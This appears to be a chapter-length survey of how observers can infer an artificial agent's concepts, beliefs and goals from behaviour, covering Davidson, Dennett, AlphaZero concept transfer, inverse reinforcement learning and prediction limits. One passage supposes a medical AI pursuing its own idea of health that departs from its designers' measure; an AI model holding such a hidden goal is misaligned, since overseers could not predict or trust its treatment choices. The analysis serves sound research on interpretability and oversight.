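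Charity still doesn't single out one interpretation. The linguist may decide that "ga" means "there" and "gai" means "rabbit", but no behaviour directly supports dividing the word that way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson agreed with Quine that several incompatible theories can make equally good sense of everything a speaker says, but did not accept Quine's conclusion that there is no fact of the matter about meaning.

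### When the agent's experience is unlike ours

The second part of charity assumes that the interpreter can imagine being in the speaker's position. This is easy with rabbits, because the linguist and the speaker have similar eyes and both notice small animals that run past. An artificial agent may have learned from a different kind of input and with different things at stake. Pae found that past experience changed how an agent encoded identical observations, so even two agents of the same design may take in a scene differently. The interpreter may therefore learn little about what such an agent has picked up by looking at the same scene.

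A charitable interpreter would have misunderstood AARON. A person who draws one figure partly hidden by another normally believes that one is behind the other, so the interpreter would have attributed that belief to the program too. An interpreter could make a similar mistake with language models. Because they learned from human text, it is easy to interpret their sentences as if a person had written them, but a model that uses the word "risky" fluently may still apply it to unfamiliar cases differently than people would.

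Davidson thought there was a limit to how different another thinker's concepts could be. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) attacks the idea that truth is relative to a scheme of concepts. He associates schemes with languages, so two thinkers would have different schemes only if nobody could translate between their languages (*Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)*, Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998). Davidson argues that we can make no good sense of this, because we can compare two points of view only if we have a common system in which to place them both, in which case they are not completely alien to each other.

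Some philosophers reply that this argument defeats only one notion of a conceptual scheme. It is more convincing against the idea of a scheme completely different from ours than against the idea of one that differs in a few places. If we could make no sense of what a system was doing, we would have little reason to credit it with concepts. But an agent could share most of our distinctions and still have a few for which we have no word, and we could start from the shared ones when trying to understand the others.

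### Does agency depend on the observer?

Dennett and Davidson both start from a system that the observer has already decided to treat as a rational agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether something is an agent depends on the observer's commitments. They take a standard four-condition definition of agency and argue that the observer has to make a choice before applying any of the conditions.

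| Condition | What the observer has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It is separate from its surroundings | Where to draw the boundary | The boundary of a learning program could enclose its whole neural network or only the last few layers |
| It is the source of its own actions | Which causes to include in the model | The same system can count as an agent under one choice of variables but not under another |
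| It has a goal | What counts as a meaningful goal | A broken thermostat that always sets 20 degrees could have the goal of setting 20 degrees |
| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed policy responds differently to different inputs, but always in the same way to the same input |

The condition about goals is the most troublesome, because any behaviour fits some goal. Indifference to every outcome, for instance, is consistent with anything a system does. Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of choices about how to apply the conditions. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames, and a proof, to later work.

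Abel and colleagues also call these choices of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong, because some frames support better predictions than others. For instance, an observer who treats a language-model agent as only its weights will predict its behaviour less well than one who also includes its stored memory. Abel and colleagues themselves, citing Dennett, suggest predictive or explanatory power as a way to choose a frame.

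Agency could be relative to a frame of reference and still be objective, as speed is. A train passenger's speed is zero relative to the seat and 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Once we choose a frame, the speed isn't a matter of opinion, and there is a rule for converting between frames. So far, though, nobody has a general rule for translating a description of an agent from one frame to another.

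Predictive success may not pick out a single best frame either. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) returned to the question of when a pattern is really there. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* describes his answer as based on how far one can compress the data. For example, a minute-by-minute record of a thermostat's heating for one day has 1,440 entries. Given the temperatures, the rule "on at 19, off at 21" can replace nearly all of them. "It wants the room at about 20 degrees" is shorter but gets more entries wrong.

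Both descriptions capture a real pattern, and which is better depends on how much accuracy the observer needs. As the philosopher McAllister points out, data contain many patterns, so we need a way to tell which ones matter. An engineer and a tenant could reasonably choose different patterns.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Researchers can use the chess program AlphaZero to test whether people can learn concepts that a machine has formed for itself. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be decoded from the activity inside its network. This fits Davidson's expectation that thinkers who deal with the same world will share much of their outlook.

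But a search for human concepts can't discover non-human ones. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may encode human concepts in a form the test didn't detect.

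In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts without deciding in advance what they were. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions probably involve something the program learned late in training.

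AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. For each position, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with some that it rated as worse. As the network processes a position, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers looked for a second list, the concept vector *v*, that gives the preferred continuation a higher score at every step:

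v · (activations in the preferred line) > v · (activations in the worse line)

The dot means multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. The inequality is reversed for concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid. The method favours vectors that are mostly zeros, on the grounds that a concept should contain nothing irrelevant.

A network with only three activations might have values of (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (3, 4, 2) in a worse one. The vector (0, 1, 0) satisfies the condition because it scores the preferred line 5 and the worse one 4. But (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1) also satisfy it, so we can't tell from this comparison which feature matters. A second worse line with activations (1, 4, 0) rules out both alternatives but not (0, 1, 0). Schut and colleagues likewise compared each preferred line with several worse ones.

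The researchers then tested whether each concept could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. They trained it on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

Next they discarded concepts that seemed familiar to people. They kept a vector only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games than from its activations on grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates. The test is rough because it measures what turns up in people's games, and grandmasters may understand some ideas that they rarely get to play.

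Finally, four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each first worked through four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles before trying new ones based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

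| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose for eight, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, the rises and falls they report imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the evidence for a gain is weaker than their figure suggests.

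It is also hard to tell what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero games, which would have helped separate this effect from learning a particular concept. Training the artificial student on examples of one concept improved its play in *random* positions more than training it on random positions did, so the chosen examples may simply be good for teaching chess in general.

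One of the concepts shows how difficult translation can be. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a Black pawn into advancing, then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which later allowed White to sacrifice its queen for long-term advantage. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice near White's own king.

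Schut and colleagues describe the idea shared by the examples as using tactical motifs to reach strategic and preventive goals, but admit that this description may be incomplete and that what unites the examples isn't immediately clear. The grandmaster who studied this concept still went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. People may therefore pick up part of a machine's concept from examples before anyone can put it into words, much as Quine's linguist starts by hearing "Gavagai!" when a rabbit appears. Two matching answers out of four don't show that the grandmaster has the same concept as AlphaZero, since a different idea could lead to the same moves.

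Conditions were unusually favourable because the grandmasters knew the rules of chess and what counted as winning, and had spent their lives studying the game, while the researchers could look inside AlphaZero's network. The grandmasters saw only behaviour, in the form of positions and continuations, but the researchers needed the network's activations to choose which examples belonged together.

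The study also does not show how much of what the grandmasters learned was particular to one agent. A second AlphaZero trained with a different random seed might form the same concepts, because it would face the same game, or it might become equally strong using different ones. If the concepts differed, an observer who had learned the first agent's concepts would have to start again with the second.

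## What can be inferred about beliefs and goals from behaviour alone?

An observer who shares an agent's concepts still has to work out what the agent wants and believes. If a warehouse robot always drives to its charging station and stays there, it may want to charge, but its movements also fit many other explanations, some of which predict different behaviour in a new warehouse.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

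Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer from an agent's behaviour the reward it pursues. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the set of all rewards for which a given policy is the best possible. This set can contain many very different rewards, a key difficulty that they call degeneracy.

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition that a reward has to meet. Suppose the reward depends only on which state the agent is in. The agent's action is then optimal if, in every state:

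average value of the states it leads to ≥ average value of the states that any other action leads to

The value of a state is its reward plus all later rewards, each discounted by a factor of γ for every step into the future.

Imagine that the robot has only two places to be, the floor and the charger, and can stay or move at each step. If it always goes to the charger and stays, the values are:

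- value of the charger = charger reward ÷ (1 − γ)
- value of the floor = floor reward + γ × value of the charger

The difference between the two values is the charger reward minus the floor reward, so the robot's behaviour is optimal whenever the charger reward is at least as high as the floor reward. Charger and floor rewards of 1 and 0 fit, as do −1 and −50. Rewards of 0 and 0 also fit, because any policy is optimal under a constant reward, as Martin points out in a university lecture.

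These rewards can lead to different behaviour when conditions change. If γ is 0.9, a robot with rewards of 1 and 0 would accept a one-off penalty of up to 9 points to reach the charger, while one with rewards of −1 and −50 would accept up to 441. An observer who has seen the robot only when the way was clear can't tell which rewards it has.

Some goals also require memory. A robot that has to fetch a parcel before charging will act differently at the same spot depending on whether it has already fetched it. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, reconstruct such goals from a robot's policy and the sequences of states that precede its choices. They assume the observer knows how the environment works, but not the rewards or the stages of the task.

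Shehab and colleagues prove that the observer needs to consider only sequences no longer than the number of states times the square of the largest possible number of stages. For 16 states and at most three stages, this is 144 steps. Longer sequences would rule out no more goals, but several may still fit, because different multi-stage goals can produce exactly the same behaviour.

### Goals and mistakes

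So far we have assumed that the robot is good at getting what it wants. Without this assumption, the robot might want to stay *away* from the charger but always choose the worst action for that purpose.

Watching the robot in more warehouses can't show whether it is maximising one reward or minimising the opposite reward, because both produce the same behaviour in every environment. The second explanation is absurd, but it isn't clear that we should reject it as too complicated, since the two are about equally simple.

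Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer can't uniquely divide a policy into a reward and a planning algorithm, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. Even with a reasonable preference for simple explanations, the observer can't distinguish the true division from others that lead to high regret, meaning that someone who acted on the inferred reward would do much worse than they could have.

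Armstrong and Mindermann were mainly concerned with people, who deviate from rational planning in systematic ways. They conclude that the observer needs "normative" assumptions, which can't come from observation alone. One such assumption might be that people rarely make the same serious mistake every day. Davidson's principle of charity and Dennett's starting assumption of rationality serve the same purpose.

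An observer of an artificial agent may have an advantage, because an engineer often knows which planning algorithm the agent uses or which reward it was trained on. That knowledge comes from the agent's design and training record, not from its behaviour.

### A rational agent in a new environment

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask whether a rational agent's behaviour in one environment is enough to predict its decisions in another, if the observer can also measure what the agent is trying to achieve.

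Bellot and colleagues describe the agent's world model as a structural causal model. This is a set of variables, such as a patient's blood pressure and recovery, with a rule that determines each variable from other variables and from hidden factors. To work out the effect of intervening on a variable, one replaces its rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged. Bellot and colleagues claim only that such a model can represent the decision-making behind the agent's behaviour, not that the agent literally contains one.

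An agent is *grounded* in an environment if it has correct beliefs about the effects of every decision available there. In symbols, P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d, where V stands for all the variables, P for the true probabilities and P̂ for the agent's beliefs. A grounded agent will choose the decision with the best average outcome in that environment. The observer can predict this choice because they know the true probabilities from watching decisions and their consequences.

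In a new environment, the observer may be able to rule out only some of the agent's possible decisions. An agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. When there are only two options, the two conditions are equivalent.

### The medical example

Bellot and colleagues imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The outcome Y is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. Blood pressure, Z, is also 0 or 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, which differ in unmeasured ways, such as fitness and attitudes to health.

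The agent has learned the effects of both treatments correctly. It must then treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. The table shows two world models the agent might have. Each pair of numbers gives the outcome with treatment 0, then with treatment 1.

| Patient type | Usual Z | Usual outcomes (both models) | First model, Z fixed at 1 | Second model, Z fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
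| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Without the second drug, the two models are identical, and an agent with either prefers treatment 1. With the drug, an agent with the first model still prefers treatment 1, by 0.8 to 0.2, but an agent with the second model prefers treatment 0, by 0.8 to 0.4.

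The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose Z was already 1. They disagree about the other three types because nobody has seen how these patients respond when their Z is 1. Patients whose Z is naturally 1 may differ in other ways from those who need a drug to get there, and the agent may believe that they do. So even though treatment 1 always works for patients whose Z is naturally 1, and treatment 0 works half the time, we can't conclude that the agent will keep choosing treatment 1.

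Two copies of this agent could therefore learn different world models, perhaps from different textbooks, and still behave identically until the second drug arrives.

### When the observer can rule something out

The observer can still set limits on what the agent believes. The 40% of patients with a Z of 1 all do well on treatment 1, so they contribute 0.4 to its average outcome. The remaining 60% could contribute anything from 0 to 0.6, so the agent must expect an average between 0.4 and 1 from treatment 1. By the same reasoning, it must expect between 0.2 and 0.8 from treatment 0.

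worst case for treatment 1 − best case for treatment 0 = 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4

worst case for treatment 0 − best case for treatment 1 = 0.2 − 1 = −0.8

If either result were positive, the observer could rule out the other treatment. Neither is positive, so the agent might choose either treatment. The observer has still learned something from the data, since without them both results would be −1.

Theorem 1 of Bellot and colleagues gives the general rule. Let z be the value that the intervention fixes and c whatever the agent knows about the case in front of it. The observer can rule out a decision d* if and only if the worst average outcome that the agent could expect from some other decision d is better than the best that it could expect from d*. In symbols, the condition is

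mq / (q + u) > (m′q′ + u′) / (q′ + u′)

Here m is the average outcome of decision d in cases with both c and z, q is the frequency of these cases, and u is the frequency of cases without z. Primed letters are the same quantities under d*. If the agent knows nothing about the individual case, both denominators equal 1, and the condition is that the difference above is positive.

Because the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, this limit applies to any method. If the condition fails for every alternative d, someone can construct a world model that fits all the observations and makes d* a sensible choice.

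The result depends heavily on how common the new conditions already were. Suppose the treatments work as before for patients with a Z of 1, but these patients make up a share p of all patients. The worst case for treatment 1 is then p, and the best case for treatment 0 is 1 − p/2. The observer can rule out treatment 0 once p exceeds two-thirds, but in the example p is only 0.4.

These worst-case limits treat every compatible world model alike, however contrived. An observer with good reason to think some models are more likely than others could make useful predictions that are only probably right. For example, if the observer knows that the agent believes no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, the tempting prediction of treatment 1 is correct. Bellot and colleagues show that even a weaker assumption of this sort tightens the limits.

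The observer also needs data on the effects of every decision, including those the agent considers worse. An agent that always gives treatment 1 provides no evidence about treatment 0, whereas one that is still learning may try both. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a world without feedback loops.

### Vague changes and hidden goals

The second drug's effect on blood pressure is known precisely, but often the agent and the observer know only that something has changed. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that the mechanism behind a variable has changed, but neither the agent nor the observer knows how, the observer can't rule out any decision, even with unlimited data from the old environment.

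Some knowledge of the new environment can help. In one version of the example, the agent moves to an older population in which Z is 1 for 90% of patients rather than 40%, but nobody knows why. The observer can then set a limit in one direction. Bellot and colleagues note that their method may miss cases in which the agent is predictable.

The observer may also be wrong to assume that the agent wants what its designers measure. Suppose the medical agent has developed its own idea of health. When the official measure classes a patient as well, the agent agrees at least 90% of the time, but nobody knows how it judges the patients classed as unwell. The worst case for treatment 1 drops from 0.4 to 0.36. The best case for treatment 0 rises from 0.8 to 1, because the agent might regard every patient who gets it as healthy. The limit therefore widens from −0.4 to −0.64.

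The table shows the results for the medical example. A positive number in either column would let the observer rule out the other treatment.

| What the observer can assume | Least advantage of treatment 1 over 0 | Least advantage of treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's beliefs about the old environment are exactly right | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
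| It has its own idea of health, which usually agrees when patients are well | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It moves to the older population | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something has changed, but nobody knows how | −1 | −1 |

Bellot and colleagues estimated the second row by random sampling. The exact limits are slightly wider, at −0.6 and −0.9, because an error of 0.1 can lower each of the relevant probabilities by at most 0.1.

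### Watching the agent in several environments

Evidence from more environments can narrow the limits and never widens them. Suppose a hospital plans to fix both blood pressure and diet at chosen values. In the agent's original hospital, 20% of patients already have both values. Treatment 1 always works for these patients and treatment 0 never does. Under the plan, treatment 1's success rate could be as low as 0.2 and treatment 0's as high as 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

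A second hospital already gives everyone the intended diet, and 60% of its patients have the intended blood pressure. If the treatments work the same way for those patients, the worst case for treatment 1 rises to 0.6 and the best case for treatment 0 falls to 0.4. The observer can now rule out treatment 0.

This works only if the agent, too, has correct beliefs about the second hospital, because the observer's knowledge of what happens there doesn't limit what the agent may believe. Adding more environments doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem either, because the limits still depend on assuming that the agent acts rationally on its beliefs.

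### Perceived fairness and harm

People may also want to know whether an agent considers its own decisions fair or harmful. Bellot and colleagues use a definition of fairness that compares a person's actual outcome with the outcome they would have had if they belonged to another group, such as another sex or race. The agent considers a decision fair if its world model predicts no difference, on average, between the two outcomes.

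Nobody observes the same person in both groups. If members of one group have an average outcome of 0.7, the agent may believe that they would have averaged anything from 0 to 1 in the other group. The difference between the two averages could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. Whatever the agent does, this range has a width of 1 and includes zero, so behaviour alone can never prove that an agent sees its decisions as unfair, or that it sees them as roughly fair.

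Behaviour reveals somewhat more about perceived harm. Under the definition Bellot and colleagues use, a decision harms someone if that person would have been better off under a default decision. In the medical example, treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%. Going by these two figures alone, an agent that replaces treatment 0 with treatment 1 might believe that the change harms nobody, or that it harms up to 40% of patients. The 40% case arises if treatment 1 fails for exactly the people treatment 0 would have helped. If treatment 1 worked less often than treatment 0, a grounded agent would have to believe that the change harms at least some people.

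### Recovering a world model by setting goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) seems to point the other way. It proves that one can recover an accurate model of the environment from the policy of any sufficiently general agent, without looking inside the agent. An agent is general in this sense if it can pursue many different goals, including long sequences of sub-goals, with a success rate not too far below the best possible.

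The method resembles learning what odds someone gives a horse by offering them bets. Suppose a robot has a button that opens a door with an unknown probability p on each press. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left and then have the door open at most r times in ten presses, or turn right and then have the door open more than r times in ten presses.

A competent robot will choose whichever is more likely. When r is 0, it will usually turn right, and when r is 10, it will turn left. As we raise r, the robot switches at about the median number of openings. If an ideal robot first turns left when r is 3, then p must be between about 0.26 and 0.36. More presses would give a more precise estimate. We can build a model of the whole environment by repeating this for every state, action and possible result.

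Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues allow for a failure rate δ. The agent's chance of achieving any goal with up to n sub-goals must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If the probability p is 0.5, an agent that can handle 101 sub-goals reveals p to within 0.1, even if it succeeds only half as often as an ideal agent. Long-term competence is essential, because Richens and colleagues also show that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step without its policy revealing anything useful about these probabilities.

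In a test in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, none of the agents met the theorem's conditions, since each failed completely at some goals. The average error still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was very small, and an agent good at everyday tasks might not be good at making a door open exactly the right number of times.

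*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that much simpler goals are enough. We can ask the robot to make the door either open r times in a row or stay shut s times in a row. Suppose it would rather try to have the door stay shut three times in a row than open once, but would rather try to have it open once than stay shut four times in a row. Then p is less than (1 − p)³ but greater than (1 − p)⁴, so two questions place p between about 0.28 and 0.32.

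Cifuentes also extends the original theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. An agent allowed to fail half the time could choose between the two options by tossing a coin, so its choices would reveal nothing.

Surprisingly, the extended theorem holds even if the agent can't tell any of the states apart. It can complete these particular goals by moving at random for long enough, so the only decision that matters is its initial bet, and for that it still has to know the odds. But the result depends on goals that refer to the true state of the world. An agent whose goals refer only to its own observations may not need to know which states produce them.

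### Why the two results are compatible

Bellot and colleagues consider an observer who watches an agent pursue one goal and then moves it to a new environment. Richens and colleagues consider an observer who can give the agent many goals in a fixed environment.

Setting more goals alone would not solve the medical example, because the method recovers the probability of each result of the agent's *own* actions, and the two medical models give the same probabilities for these. Their predictions differ when something else fixes the patient's blood pressure. If prescribing the second drug were one of the agent's actions, we could set goals that involve the drug and see which effects the agent expects.

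Richens and colleagues also argue that coping with new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose two variables always change together. To plan in a familiar environment, the agent needs to know only how likely each combination is after each of its actions, not which variable causes the other. The causal direction matters in a new environment where someone else changes one of the variables directly.

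The two studies also refer to different world models. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds in the real world, so their method recovers how the real world works. To explain a particular agent, an observer often also needs to know its mistaken beliefs, because its individual history may have produced them. Richens and colleagues note that the same method recovers the agent's own model if we instead assume that the agent acts almost optimally *according to that model*.

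But this brings back the problem of separating beliefs from mistakes. If the robot bets on the wrong number of openings, it may believe the wrong probability, or it may believe the right one and get the arithmetic wrong.

### Beliefs and goals as an interpretation

Richens and colleagues describe their method as completing a set of three. Planning produces a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning looks for the goal given a policy and a world model, and their method recovers the world model from a policy and a goal. An observer of an unfamiliar agent may know only the policy, and would then lack an input that each of the last two methods requires.

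*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) defines exactly what it means to say that a system acts *as if* it had certain beliefs and goals. The framework is inspired by Dennett's intentional stance.

McGregor and colleagues start with the system's complete policy, which gives the probability of each action after any possible sequence of inputs. The observer invents an environment that could receive these actions and send back inputs. This environment also produces a success signal, which the system can't see. They call the environment and its signal a teleo-environment. It represents the system's supposed beliefs and goal, and need not resemble the system's real surroundings.

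The observer may attribute these beliefs and this goal to the system if its policy is optimal in the invented environment, meaning that no other policy is more likely to succeed at least once. On this account, "the robot believes the charger is on the left and wants to charge" means that the robot's behaviour would be optimal if the charger were on the left and charging counted as success.

In this framework, every system has at least one interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals. If a system's behaviour involves no randomness, the observer can always invent an environment in which only that behaviour is optimal, because any departure from it makes success permanently impossible. This is as true of a vending machine as of a chess program, so having such an interpretation doesn't distinguish agents from other systems.

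Different combinations of beliefs and goals can also explain the same behaviour, as McGregor and colleagues show with an example that this game adapts. A player wants to win at least one prize. In the first round, the player either wins a prize, with a probability of 0.9, and goes to room X, or wins nothing and goes to room Y. The rooms look identical, and nobody tells the player whether they won. In room X, button A wins a second prize, while in room Y, button B wins a first one. The player should press B, even though they are probably in room X, because a second prize is worth nothing to them.

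An observer who sees the player press B could say the player believes this is room Y, although the odds are nine to one against it. Another could say the player thinks this is probably room X but doesn't care about a second prize. Both interpretations fit everything the player does. In the first, the player updates its beliefs as if it had learned that it had not yet succeeded, a rule McGregor and colleagues call value-laden filtering. In the second, it updates them by ordinary Bayesian reasoning from what it has seen.

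No test of behaviour could distinguish the two interpretations of the player, because both describe the same complete policy, which includes the player's response to every possible input. The two medical models, by contrast, lead to different choices once the second drug arrives, so an observer could distinguish them by running a copy of the agent on simulated patients who take that drug.

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't rank interpretations, although Dennett thought some were much more useful than others. They suspect the difference has to do with limits on what real agents can remember and compute. An observer also has a practical reason to reject an environment in which any departure from the actual behaviour means failure. Describing that environment requires already knowing everything the system would do, so the interpretation can't predict anything new.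 "The robot wants to charge" is more useful because an observer can infer it from a few trips and then use it to predict where the robot will go in a warehouse it has never visited.

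## Does watching an agent learn reveal more than watching it perform?

A robot that always drives straight to its charger must value the charger at least as much as the floor, but an observer can't tell how much more. Someone who had watched the robot learn the route would have seen it try other places and give them up, some after one visit and some after fifty. These mistakes and corrections contain information that is missing from the finished behaviour. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) recall in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked in 1998 whether one could determine an agent's reward "by observation during, rather than after, learning".

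### When a learner gives up on an option

Guo and colleagues study learners that choose repeatedly between options with random payoffs. The observer sees the choices but not the payoffs. One of these learners tries every remaining option once per round, and drops an option when its average payoff falls too far below the best average. The threshold shrinks as evidence accumulates. At the moment the learner drops an option, the difference between the two averages must be close to the threshold, so an observer who knows the rule can calculate it:

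gap ≈ 2 × √(2 ln T ÷ n)

Here T is the total number of choices the learner will make, and n is how often it tried the option before dropping it. If T is 10,000, an option dropped after 1,000 tries is worse than the best one by about 0.27, and an option dropped after only 250 tries is worse by about 0.54, but the finished agent would ignore both.

Guo and colleagues prove that if an agent tries an option n times, no method can reliably estimate that option's payoff with an error much smaller than 1/√n. Their own method comes close to this limit, and even an observer who saw the payoffs would do only about as well. A good learner abandons bad options sooner than a bad learner does, so the payoffs of those options are harder to estimate from watching it.

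Mistakes are not always informative, however. Another learner might choose at random for a fixed period and then commit to the option with the best average. Its random choices don't depend on the payoffs, so the observer finds out only which option had the best average. To learn more, the observer needs a learner that takes longer to give up an inferior option when its payoff is closer to the best.

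### Learning from a learner

*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) had already covered tasks with many steps. In its example, Bob, who speaks no Japanese, watches his friend Alice learn a traditional Japanese board game by playing against her grandfather. The question is whether Bob could work out the aim of the game and end up beating them both. He has an advantage over someone who watches only an expert, because Alice's mistakes also show him what to avoid.

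Jacq and colleagues assume that the learner improves steadily, so that each new policy earns more than the one before. To calculate the reward, they also assume a particular kind of improvement. The learner estimates the value Q of each action, which is the total reward it can expect if it takes that action and then follows its old policy. (Q also includes a small bonus for keeping its choices varied.) Its new policy favours actions with higher values:

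new probability of an action ∝ exp(Q ÷ τ)

The number τ controls how random the choices are. An observer who knows the old policy π₁ and the new policy π₂ can reverse this step:

reward = τ ln π₂(action | state) + τγ × D

D measures how much the policy changed in the states that the action leads to, and γ is the discount on future rewards. The logarithm gives the value of the action, including everything that follows, and the second term converts this into a reward for the action alone.

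The inferred reward may still differ from the true reward by bonuses that the learner gains on entering a state and loses on leaving it. These bonuses don't affect which policy is best in the same environment, but they may if the environment starts to work differently.

Jacq and colleagues tested the formula in a small grid world using a random policy, which scored −19.7, and the same policy after one improvement step, which scored 0.72. An agent that learned from the recovered reward scored 5.68, the best possible. An observer can therefore learn to do a task much better than the agent it watched.

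They then tested their method on four simulated robots, using a scale where the learner's first policy scores 0 and the last policy observed scores 1. On three of the robots, the observer's agent scored between 1.40 and 1.54. On the fourth, a one-legged hopper, it scored −0.99, far worse than the learner's first policy. The hopper often fell over early in training and could not get up, and Jacq and colleagues suspect that their method inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding. The observer has to recognise a mistake to learn from it. Labelling the failures may help, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) cites earlier work in which failed demonstrations made the reward less ambiguous.

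### Following the gradient

Many learners don't improve steadily. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) assume only that each change in the policy is a step along the gradient, the direction in which expected reward increases fastest. This assumption allows for unsteady improvement, because a step that is too large can make the policy worse.

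They write the reward as a weighted sum of features that the observer chooses in advance. In one of their tests, the features are five areas of a grid, with weights of −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, each step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηₜ Gₜ ω

where ηₜ is the step size and ω is the list of unknown weights. The table of numbers Gₜ gives the effect of a small change in each part of θ on how much of each feature the agent can expect to encounter. The observer looks for the weights that best explain all the steps, by minimising the sum of the squared errors:

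Σ ‖(θₜ₊₁ − θₜ) − ηₜ Gₜ ω‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points on a graph, and it usually has an exact solution:

ω = (Σ ηₜ² GₜᵀGₜ)⁻¹ Σ ηₜ Gₜᵀ(θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)

Suppose a learner chooses between options A and B, and picks A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The gradient of its expected reward is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two rewards. It starts with θ at 0, so p is 0.5 and p(1 − p) is 0.25. The step size is 1, and the observer sees θ move to 0.1:

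0.1 = 1 × 0.25 × (reward of A − reward of B)

The difference is therefore 0.1 ÷ 0.25 = 0.4. The learner still picks B 47.5% of the time, but the observer already knows how much better A is. If the observer measures the next step as 0.09, that step alone implies a difference of 0.36, and a least-squares fit to both steps gives an estimate of 0.38.

A finished agent that always picks A reveals only the sign of the difference. Its p is 1, so p(1 − p) is 0 and θ doesn't change, however large the difference is. The estimate becomes sensitive to measurement error even before p reaches 1. When p is 0.99, an error of 0.001 in measuring the change in θ shifts the estimated difference by 0.1, compared with 0.004 at the start.

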